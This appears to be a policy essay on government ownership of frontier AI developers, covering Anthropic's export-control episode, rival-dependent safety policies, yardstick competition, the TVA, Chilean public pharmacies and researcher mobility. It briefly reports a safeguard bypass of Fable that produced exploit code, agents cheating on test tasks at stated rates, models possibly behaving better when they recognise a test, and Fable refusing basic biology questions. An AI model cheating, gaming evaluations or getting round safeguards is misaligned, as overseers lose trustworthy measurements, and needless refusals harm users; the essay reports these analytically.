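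The growth later slowed. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered poor by Anthropic's standards and weak next to OpenAI. Mowshowitz's explanations are mostly about the product: customers disliked several Claude models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems with data retention. A company with demand this strong can afford to lose even the Pentagon as a customer, but a public owner shouldn't assume that a struggling developer could do the same.

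### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made the same point in an interview with Hendrix, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*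 (2026). The bypass had removed a protection from Fable that GPT-5.5 never had. Stamos suggested that officials either had panicked about something they did not fully understand or were punishing a company they disliked.

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence. In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks, over 99% of the time, the technique Amazon found, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests, and faster warnings about misuse.

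Fable was too new for many businesses to depend on it, which limited the damage. Stamos thought withdrawing the older Opus 4.8 would have brought down company systems around the world, and expected businesses, especially abroad, to now keep an open-weight model as a backup. The consultancy Forrester wrote in *Total Recall* that buyers now also had to consider who could switch a model off and how little warning they would get.

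*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the Chinese lab Z.ai's release of its open-weight GLM-5.2 as a direct response to the directive, along with the release of a Japanese model that its maker, Sakana, advertised as free of export-control risk. Such models take more than a few days to train, so both already existed when the directive was issued. The directive may have changed when the companies released them and how they sold them. It could still increase risky development later if the customers it scared away pay for larger training runs elsewhere.

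*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that Fable came back refusing basic biology questions and sending routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8. But business customers were still paying premium prices in late July despite their irritation with the cost and restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The company adjusted its safety interventions again in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Customers seem willing to tolerate a good deal of caution from a model that is among the best available.

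Anthropic wrote the two military prohibitions itself, and a government issued the June order using its export laws, so neither constraint came from an owner. These episodes give a rough idea of how much a constraint sets back a strong developer in the short run, but they are much weaker evidence about ownership, because a government would be unlikely to blacklist a company it owned.

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, ask how the dispute would have gone if the government had been a significant shareholder as well as a customer. The government might have got its way quietly, because with control of the board, Hegseth would not have needed the courts to get "any lawful use". An owned developer can become less cautious than its rivals if its owner wants it to.

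The political damage may also outlast either episode. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that its public positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, but did not promise to change those positions.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

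Anthropic held out against the Pentagon, but it has been less willing to restrain its own development alone. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

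OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

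On 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay critical of the change, the company replaced that commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

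The two decisions are consistent, because Anthropic lost a contract by refusing surveillance work but risked losing its place at the frontier if it paused. A public owner should expect more resistance to limits on training than to limits on how customers may use the finished model.

Rivals' carelessness is a better reason to loosen safeguards against some dangers than against others. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger. But each careless developer adds a separate risk of losing control of its own system. If three developers each have an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster this way, a fourth with the same risk raises the chance of at least one disaster from 27.1% to 34.4%.

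These clauses can also trigger one another. Once one company lowers its safeguards to match a careless rival, a third can cite both as precedents. Such a clause may encourage rivals to follow, but managers who want to move faster will tend to conclude that a rival has already broken the rules. A controlling public owner could delete the clause at its own developer, or decide itself when the clause is used.

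Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for weaker safety promises. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Between October 2024 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion, to $965 billion. Sales probably explain nearly all of that rise, which weakens the hope that the market will reward caution.

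### Whether safer models are weaker

If safety made models less capable, the most capable ones should behave worst. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The ranks below come from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026).

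| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Capability rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 3 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Below the top three |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Below the top three |

The three most capable models in the table cheated far less than the two least capable, so there is no sign here that good conduct requires a weak product. The table shows little else. The order of cheating rates among the top three is weak evidence of a link with capability, because half of the six possible orders would match the capability ranking at least as well. The gap between the top three and the bottom two is much larger, but five models from four companies are too few to show what caused it.

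Good conduct in tests could have several causes. A developer with more money can pay for both better training and more safety work. Capability may also produce some of the good conduct, because a more capable model can often finish a task honestly where a weaker one has to cheat or fail. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Ownership can't explain the difference between two of Google's own models, which had cheating rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. That gap is far wider than the one between Google's better model and OpenAI's.

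Cheating is also only one kind of unsafe conduct. A low cheating rate is weak evidence of whether a company delays a dangerous release or would stop a training run, the decisions a public owner would most want to control. A better test would follow the same developers before and after one of them had to meet a standard, and compare the change in its safety, sales and model quality with the changes at its rivals.

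### State-owned firms and the price of support

*Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) compared state-owned, private, and mixed-ownership companies among the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. State-owned and mixed-ownership companies were less profitable and less efficient than similar private ones. Mixed ownership did no better than full state ownership and may have done worse, which is discouraging for anyone planning a partial stake.

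Caves and Christensen compared Canada's public railway with its private rival in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment* (1980) and found no evidence that the public one performed worse. They attributed the usual inefficiency of state firms to a lack of competition. In *Government Ownership and the Performance of Government-Linked Companies* (2006), Ang and Ding found that investors valued Singapore's state-linked companies more highly than comparable private ones. Temasek, which holds many of the state's stakes, leaves day-to-day management to the companies.

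These results suggest that a publicly owned AI developer could stay competitive if it faced real rivals and its owner did not interfere in everything, but their relevance to AI is doubtful. A railway can survive slow decisions that would make a frontier developer lose its lead, and it can keep its engineers without matching the pay of the world's richest companies. The studies also measure profit, efficiency and market value, so a firm that gave up some profit for safety would look unsuccessful even if it did what its owner wanted.

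A state can cover that loss, which may turn the handicap into an unfair advantage. It can do this through cheap equity as well as grants. If a public fund puts $10 billion into a developer that returns 4% a year, when private investors would have demanded 10%, the developer receives a subsidy of $600 million a year. The OECD (2019), in *Measuring Distortions in International Markets*, looked for this kind of support in the semiconductor industry, which is closer to AI than railways are. It found that governments had given 21 large chip companies more than $50 billion in total support over five years, and that cheap equity was concentrated in China.

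A subsidy can still reduce risk. In the hypothetical three-firm market, suppose a standard costs the owned firm 2 per unit and halves its risk per unit. A subsidy of 2 per unit restores the firm's output, and total risk falls from 7.75 to 7.5 because the firm wins back customers from riskier rivals. A subsidy of 4 lowers total risk to 7.25, but it leaves each rival with a profit of 6.25, compared with 9 before the standard, which gives the rivals a fair complaint. Each extra unit of subsidy adds 0.75 units to the owned firm's output and takes 0.5 from its rivals, so it lowers total risk only if the owned firm's risk per unit is below two-thirds of theirs. If the standard is too weak to bring the firm's risk down to that level, the subsidy raises total risk.

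Huddleston and DeHaven, who oppose state stakes altogether, add that regulators may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the state's own company, and that procurement offices may favour it. Both would weaken the case for ownership as a safety measure, since the developer would gain customers without becoming any safer. Paying only for audited safety costs would be harder to abuse than supplying cheap capital, which the developer could spend on a larger training run.

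## Public firms as a standard of comparison for private competitors

If a public owner pays only for audited safety costs, it can also publish the audited figures. Developers can say that a safeguard would cost too much, and outsiders can rarely check because the costs are in the developers' own books. That claim would be much easier to test if a publicly owned developer had run the same safeguard for a year and its owner had published the cost.

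A public firm could also win customers from careless rivals, which would then have to improve to get them back, and regulators could expect every developer to match its results. None of this requires the public owner to hold shares in the rivals, so it might narrow the coverage gap cheaply. But private competitors do not always respond to a public firm by copying it.

### Paying firms by comparison

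When a regulator bases a monopoly's price on the monopoly's own costs, the monopoly has little reason to cut them, because any savings lower the price. Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of other, identical firms instead.

Suppose three electricity companies serve separate towns and each has costs of $10 per unit. Each may charge the average cost of the other two, which is also $10. If the first company cuts its costs to $8, its own price stays at $10 and it keeps the extra $2 per unit. The other two may now charge only $9, so they lose $1 on every unit until they cut their costs too. No company's costs affect its own price, so each keeps the full benefit of any saving. Shleifer shows that in equilibrium each company reduces its costs by the socially efficient amount.

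Shleifer compares the scheme to the way Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case. This rewards a hospital for treating patients efficiently, but also for sending them home too soon. AI developers would face the same temptation if a regulator reimbursed each one for the average safety spending of the others, because a developer could skip its tests and keep the money.

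It would be safer to compare results. Suppose a regulator counts serious incidents per million tasks at three hypothetical developers, and sets a fee of $10 million for each incident above the average of the other two, with a matching reward for each one below:

| Developer | Incidents per million tasks | Average of the other two | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | Receives $30 million |
| B | 6 | 6 | None |
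| C | 8 | 5 | Pays $30 million |

The payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs no public money. Each developer gains $10 million by lowering its rate by one incident, whatever the others do, so it will keep lowering its rate until the next reduction costs more than $10 million.

The scheme fails if the developers collude. If all three leave their rates at 6, none pays anything and all save the cost of improving. A public developer with a rate of 2 would undermine the collusion by lowering the average against which each private developer is compared to about 4.7, so each would owe about $13 million. If the regulator used the public developer alone as the benchmark, each would owe $40 million.

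Differences between firms are harder to deal with. Shleifer's mechanism can adjust for observable differences, such as the age of a hospital's patients. With hundreds of hospitals, a regulator can estimate how much age adds to costs. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one may sell mainly to programmers while another runs a chatbot that teenagers use. Each can claim that its case is special, and the regulator will have too few comparable firms to prove it wrong.

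The regulator also has to count the incidents. Developers find most of their own failures, so a fee per incident would penalize those that search hardest for them. An honest public developer might then have the worst record in the industry. Outside testers avoid this problem by running every model through the same scenarios, as Gray Swan did to test for cheating, but developers can train for a test they know.

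Developers cannot be ranked by their risk of causing a catastrophe by counting past catastrophes. A developer with a 1% chance of causing one each year has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and a developer with a tenth of that annual risk has about a 99% chance. Yardstick competition is therefore better suited to common failures, such as leaked data or agents that delete files, than to the dangers that would most worry a public owner.

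### How a public competitor can lower welfare

A public firm that competes for customers affects the market even if no regulator uses its figures. Economists call a market with a few sellers, at least one of them public, a mixed oligopoly. In *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, De Fraja and Delbono (1989) found that a public firm that wants to maximise welfare should act as if it wanted only profit when it has enough private rivals. Welfare here means the benefit to consumers plus the profits of all the firms.

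In *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, Poyago-Theotoky models a market in which one public firm and n private firms sell identical products and choose their output at the same time. The price is a − Q, where a is the size of the market and Q is total output. A firm that makes q units pays a fixed cost plus kq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

The public firm expands until the price equals the cost of its last unit. Private firms stop earlier, because selling more would lower the price of everything they already sell. The equilibrium outputs are:

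public firm: a(1 + k) ÷ [(1 + k)² + nk]

each private firm: ak ÷ [(1 + k)² + nk]

If the public firm maximises profit as well, every firm produces a ÷ (2 + k + n). With a = 12 and k = 1, and leaving out fixed costs, which are the same in both cases, welfare is:

| Private firms | Public firm maximises welfare | Public firm maximises profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.08 | 45.00 |
| 2 | 52.00 | 51.84 |
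| 3 | 55.84 | 56.00 |
| 5 | 60.44 | 60.75 |

With three private rivals, a public firm that tries to do good leaves society slightly worse off. It makes 3.43 units while each rival makes 1.71. Consumers benefit because the price is 3.43 instead of 4. But the public firm's last unit costs 3.43 to make, about twice what it would cost a private rival. With only one or two private rivals, the benefit of the lower price outweighs this waste. With more rivals, competition already keeps the price low, so the public firm's extra output achieves less.

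The public firm does better if it can commit to its output before its rivals choose theirs. With three rivals, it would then make only 2.63 units, leaving more of the production to them, and welfare would rise to 56.25. It could reach the same result without moving first if its owner told it to give welfare 57% of the weight in its decisions and profit 43%. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Matsumura showed in 1998 that when one public firm competes with one private firm, it is best for private investors to own part of the public firm. This supports partial state ownership, but only on grounds of price and cost.

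The result depends on each additional unit costing more to make than the last. If every firm could make any number of units at the same constant cost per unit, the public firm would sell at cost and the private firms would produce nothing. Rising costs are plausible for a developer short of chips, but less so for one with spare capacity.

The welfare losses are also small, about 0.3% with three rivals, and the model leaves out safety. Suppose each unit sold by a private firm does some harm to outsiders, while the public firm's product does none. When the public firm expands, it takes sales from its more dangerous rivals. With three rivals, a harm of about 0.19 per unit, or a twentieth of the price, is enough to make the welfare-maximising public firm the better choice again. De Fraja and Delbono's result is therefore a reason not to expand a public developer merely to lower AI prices, but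 it is a much weaker objection to expanding one that is safer than its rivals.

A real public firm may not maximise welfare. Sappington and Sidak, in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, find that a firm less focused on profit can have stronger incentives than a private one to sell below cost, raise its rivals' costs and keep new competitors out. If a public developer's own results became the legal standard, it could easily raise its rivals' costs by lobbying for whichever safety measure was cheap for it and expensive for them.

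### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The best-known attempt to use a public firm as a yardstick began in 1933, when Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. According to Financial History (2022), President Franklin Roosevelt believed that the TVA could charge less than private companies and so show what electricity was really worth.

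Financial History reports that nearby private utilities, such as Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power, lowered their rates by an average of 30%, and that their customers then used more electricity. A company that cuts its price by 30% has to sell 43% more to earn the same revenue. The companies had feared they could not do this, but they continued to make respectable profits. The TVA seems to have shown them that their customers would buy enough extra electricity at lower rates to keep them profitable, which they had been unwilling to test themselves.

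The TVA's contribution to the cut is less certain. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, collected prices from more than 15,000 American markets. For typical household use, the difference between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940. Public ownership may have had no effect on prices, or it may have forced private companies to match public prices. Kitchens and Jaworski lean towards the second explanation, that private companies kept their prices down because a town unhappy with its supplier could set up a public one.

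In *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, Emmons (1993) also found that the New Deal's mixture of direct and indirect competition worked better than the traditional regulation of electricity monopolies. But the TVA was only one part of that mixture.

Private operators commonly objected that a government business was an unfair yardstick for their rates because it paid no taxes or interest and set nothing aside for worn-out equipment, according to Time's *T. V. A. Rates*. The TVA tried to answer this objection in advance when it set its rates, but the argument lasted for decades.

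Later critics estimated the size of the TVA's advantages. *Competition*, a newspaper article hostile to the TVA, said that investor-owned companies paid about 23 cents of every dollar of revenue in taxes, while the TVA paid only 6.8 cents. If those figures are right, an equally efficient private company would have had to charge about a fifth more. A letter in American Heritage said that government backing saved the TVA about $60 million in interest on a 30-year bond of $100 million, or $2 million a year. Both sources were partisan, but the advantages they describe were real, and anyone who compared only prices would credit them to good management.

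After the Supreme Court dismissed the utilities' lawsuit in 1939, the TVA and 33 local public distributors also bought Tennessee Electric Power, one of the private companies the TVA might have been compared with, for $78.4 million. *Financial History* concludes that the yardstick idea was "controversial and unworkable", even though private prices fell. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) calls the TVA's record decidedly mixed, although the TVA supplies cheaper and cleaner electricity than investor-owned utilities do.

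A public AI developer would face the same dispute over subsidies, because cheap state capital would make its safeguards look more affordable than they are for a private firm. Its owner could avoid some of this dispute by publishing the hours testers worked, the chips they used and the days of delay instead of dollar amounts, since those figures do not change with the interest rate.

Other parts of the TVA's experience apply less well to AI. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever sells it, so electricity customers could see at once that they were paying too much, whereas AI customers cannot see whether one model is safer than another. The utilities also recovered much of their lost revenue through higher sales, but a developer that adds a safeguard may not gain sales to make up for lost revenue. No town can threaten to replace its AI supplier with a frontier model of its own.

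### Chile's public pharmacies

In Chile, a public competitor had the opposite effect on private prices. Three chains controlled about 80% of the private pharmacy market, and in 2008 a scandal broke over their collusion. In October 2015 the mayor of a large county opened a public pharmacy that sold medicines without seeking a profit. The idea was popular and other mayors copied it. By the end of 2018, 146 of the 344 counties had public pharmacies.

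Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (*The Economics of the Public Option*, 2024) used the public pharmacies' different opening dates to measure what happened to private ones. Counties that opened a public pharmacy were richer and more populous than those that did not. But among the counties that opened one, the timing had little to do with the local medicine market, and private prices and sales had not been moving differently beforehand. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the later changes to the public pharmacies.

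The public pharmacies charged on average 34% of the private price for the same drugs, but each county had only one. It was typically more than twice as far away as the nearest private pharmacy, with shorter opening hours and longer waits. For a given active ingredient, public pharmacies stocked about 2 products and private pharmacies about 15.

Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the area were selling about 4% less, and their prices had risen by 1%.

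Private pharmacies in Chile probably raised their prices because the customers who cared most about price left, and those who stayed were willing to pay for convenience. Losing customers also gave the pharmacies a reason to cut prices, but this effect was weaker.

People who switched to public pharmacies saved about $144 a year, and people who stayed with private ones paid about $2 more because private prices rose. Atal and colleagues estimate that public pharmacies in every county would cut the nation's spending on medicines by 1.6%, slightly more than the pharmacies would cost. Ignoring the rise in private prices would overstate the saving by more than 60%.

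Most studies have found that private prices fall when a public firm competes. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022), in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, found that hundreds of government milk shops in Mexico lowered the price of privately sold milk by 2.4%. Chile is an exception, but it shows that whether private prices rise or fall depends on which customers the public firm attracts.

### If cautious customers leave

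A customer who cares about safety is the AI equivalent of a price-sensitive patient. Suppose a private developer has 100 business customers, each worth $1 million a year, and spends $20 million a year on a safeguard. If it dropped the safeguard, 30 cautious customers would leave. It would lose $30 million to save $20 million, so it keeps the safeguard.

Now a public developer enters the market with a very safe but less capable model, and 20 of the cautious customers move to it. The private developer has 80 customers left, of whom only 10 would leave if it dropped the safeguard. Dropping it now costs $10 million and still saves $20 million, so the private developer drops it. This leaves its 80 remaining customers worse off, although the 20 who moved are better protected. This is leakage, and it happens even though the public developer has done exactly what its owner wanted.

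The outcome could be different if the public model were nearly as good as its rivals in other respects. It would then attract ordinary customers as well as cautious ones, and private developers might have to match its safeguards to win them back. Simulations by Atal and colleagues offer some support for this, since the established firm could keep its prices higher when the new competitor's quality was lower.

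No study has tested whether AI customers sort themselves like this, and the pharmacies changed their prices, not the safety of their medicines. Sorting also matters only for harms that customers care about. A bank will pay to keep its own records from leaking, so a private developer loses an incentive to protect data when the bank leaves. Few customers pay extra to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, so private developers would lose little pressure to prevent that kind of harm if customers left.

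### Publicly built AI models

Some public institutions already build their own AI models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of language models from two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project's stated aims are to be open, comply with the law and serve many languages. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and never competed with the leading models of its day.

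Apertus can be a useful standard of comparison for the things it was built to do. If a private developer says it cannot document its training data or leave out text that website owners don't want used, regulators can point to a public project that did both on a far smaller budget. The developer can reply that a frontier model needs more data, but then has to explain how much more and why.

The comparison is much less informative about dangerous abilities. A model that cannot find serious software vulnerabilities does not need safeguards like those on Fable 5, so its makers cannot show what such safeguards cost or how many customers they drive away. Apertus is also an open-weight model, so its makers cannot see what happens when it runs on other people's computers and cannot supply an incident rate.

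Apertus's distance from the frontier also makes sorting more likely. Organisations that care a great deal about openness or data rights may accept a weaker model, while most others will stay with the private developers. Apertus is probably too small for this sorting to have changed any private developer's behaviour, but a government that spent much more on a model that still lagged well behind could get the Chilean result.

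A state could try to build a public model that matches the best private ones, but Anthropic's long-term commitments show how expensive that would be. A public owner that controlled an existing frontier developer would have a better standard of comparison. It could publish how long each test took, how many chips the test used, and how often a safeguard blocked a harmless request. An owner with a 5% stake and no board seat could only ask for those figures, and the company could refuse to let it publish them.

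## Researchers who move to less constrained developers

A controlling owner can decide what its developer publishes, but it has far less say over where the developer's researchers take their knowledge. If a safety standard slows their work, some may leave for a rival without one. The rival then gets better at building the kind of model the owner wanted to hold back.

Researchers can take what they learned from making a model to a less constrained developer, even if their former employer's security is perfect. A developer can encrypt a model's weights (its trained parameters) and keep them on guarded servers, but it cannot do the same with what its researchers know.

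### What leaves with a researcher

Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. An experienced engineer may recognise early that a training run is going wrong and know which fix to try first. Researchers also know about their employer's unpublished methods and its failures. Suppose a lab tested ten ways of training a model to use software tools, at $5 million each, and one worked. Without copying any files, someone who worked on the project can tell a new employer which one to start with, saving it up to $45 million.

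Researchers sometimes move in groups. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left Google DeepMind. Hiring people who already work well together saves an employer the months that strangers would need to learn to do so.

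When researchers leave a developer, it may become less safe as well as less capable. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes frontier organisations as constantly losing operational understanding through turnover. Once the engineer who knows why a safeguard exists has left, a colleague may remove it because it looks like a nuisance.

### Where researchers are going

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map how AI staff moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of recipient firms took 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But in the United States, about 73% of the firms at the centre of the network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network for other jobs. A developer that becomes a worse place to work could therefore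 lose its position quickly. However, the data end before the current competition for staff and include AI jobs at companies such as Walmart.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. The first two columns below give its results, as reported by Nolan. The last column gives older estimates by the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in Fortune (2025). These estimates deserve less weight.

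| Developer | Hires per leaver | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Retention of staff hired in the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

A fast-growing company can score well on hires per leaver even if many of its staff leave. Dividing its annual percentage growth in headcount by the hires-per-leaver ratio minus one gives a rough number of leavers for every 100 staff at the start of the year. If 2025 was a typical year, Anthropic lost about 7 per 100 and OpenAI about 21.

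Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic's lead suggests that safety rules were not the main reason for leaving, since it published its safety policy before its rivals did and fell out with the Pentagon over its restrictions. But money and success could easily hide a smaller effect of such rules. The current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet listed, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race.

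Safety rules are not on that list, but the last item should worry a public owner. If a safety standard caused the owner's developer to lose its lead, researchers could leave even if none of them minded the tests.

Other researchers leave to start companies. David Silver left Google DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. A public owner has no shares in such a company unless it buys some, so a new firm that reaches the frontier widens the coverage gap. Few new firms will reach the frontier soon, since Silver's $1.1 billion is tiny beside Anthropic's long-term commitments. A researcher who joins an established rival, by contrast, can use its computing power immediately.

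### Leaving because the rules are too weak

Safety researchers sometimes leave for the opposite reason. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, publicly complained that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic.

If a capability researcher leaves for a lab without a testing rule because the rule slowed their work, the rule has caused leakage. If a safety researcher leaves because managers ignore the tests, the owner may need a stricter rule. Both departures count the same in Zeki's and SignalFire's figures. An owner could learn more by having someone outside the developer's management interview everyone who resigns.

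### What non-compete agreements achieve

A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining or founding a rival, usually for one or two years after they leave. Michigan refused to enforce such agreements until March 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of antitrust law. Lawyers active at the time said they had not expected the change, which makes it a good natural experiment.

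In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. In this draft of the study, Michigan inventors outside the car industry saw their rate of moving fall by 19.8% relative to inventors in the other states. The rate fell further for inventors who specialised in a narrow field, as many AI researchers do, and for those whose work built heavily on their employer's own patents.

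Even a reduction of that size would not keep a widely known method secret. If ten of a developer's researchers know an important method and 20% of its researchers leave each year, the chance that at least one of the ten leaves within a year is 89%. A non-compete that cuts departures by a fifth lowers that chance to about 83%. Without a non-compete, telling only three people would lower it to 49%, though fewer colleagues could then notice a danger in the method.

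Most leading American developers could not use non-competes because they employ many of their researchers in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop anyone from practising a lawful profession, and California courts do not let employers avoid this by choosing another state's law. Marx and colleagues also cite evidence that founders start proportionally more biotechnology firms in states that refuse to enforce non-competes.

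Where a public owner can enforce non-compete agreements, it may lose some of its best people to places that don't enforce them. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) measured how often a patent showed that its inventor had left for a state without enforcement. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, the rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32% there and fell from 0.20% to 0.13% in the comparison states. Among Michigan inventors with more collaborators than the median, it more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.51%. These rates are low, but a frontier developer may depend on a few dozen such people.

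Mueller estimates that 1.5 in 100 inventors get around a non-compete each year by moving to an employer in a more distant market, rather than to a direct rival, and become less productive there. An economist would call that a waste, but an owner worried about dangerous AI would consider it close to ideal for a departing researcher to leave the frontier and work on something else.

The evidence on innovation shows the same conflict. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that when states made non-competes easier to enforce, firms invested more in research but produced fewer patents, and people started fewer businesses. In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) also found less innovation, especially among the most novel patents, probably because less knowledge passed between firms.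 An owner might welcome a slower spread of dangerous capabilities, but non-competes would also slow the spread of safety techniques.

These studies examine laws that covered every employer in a state. If only one developer restricted its staff, applicants would have an obvious reason to go elsewhere. Even under Michigan's general rule, according to a local lawyer, employers became less keen on non-competes once they realised that the agreements also made hiring harder.

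### What an owner can offer or demand

Higher pay is the simplest alternative and doesn't silence anyone, but it is expensive. TalentProfile, a recruiting blog and so a weak source, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $1.5 million in average stock-based compensation at OpenAI. Raising that by a fifth for 1,000 researchers would cost $300 million, and taxpayers might object to funding it.

A developer can also grant shares that vest gradually over many years, so that employees who leave early forfeit the rest. But a rich rival can compensate a recruit for the forfeited shares. Long vesting also gives staff a reason to oppose any delay that might lower the share price, and makes it costly to resign in protest.

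The worst exit terms are like those journalists revealed at OpenAI in May 2024, which threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company dropped the terms. A public owner should forbid such terms because it depends on employees to tell it when managers are hiding a danger.

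Paid notice periods work by letting a researcher's knowledge go out of date. Six months is a long time in frontier AI, so notice periods could be more useful there than in most industries. But the developer has to pay the researcher not to work, and employees in California can usually resign at once.

Secrecy agreements are easier to break in practice than to escape legally. Marx and colleagues explain in the 2008 Michigan study that an employer may struggle to detect or prove a breach. An honest employee will still obey a broad agreement, even when the secret is that a model failed its safety tests. The owner could use agreements that protect training methods but exempt reports of danger made to regulators, outside evaluators or the owner itself. Some people would misuse that exemption, but a confidential channel would limit the damage.

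Restrictions on publishing can also drive researchers away. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers and made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. The founder of Zeki noted that the lab's hiring position worsened as these rules tightened, although rivals were making large cash offers at the same time. A public owner could keep capability methods secret and guarantee prompt publication of safety work. Safety papers would still need review, because a paper on how a safeguard fails can help an attacker, and the delays would irritate some of the researchers the guarantee was meant to attract.

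### States that restrict travel

A government can restrain researchers in ways that an employer cannot. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long applied such controls to academics and managers of state companies. In April, officials had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026).

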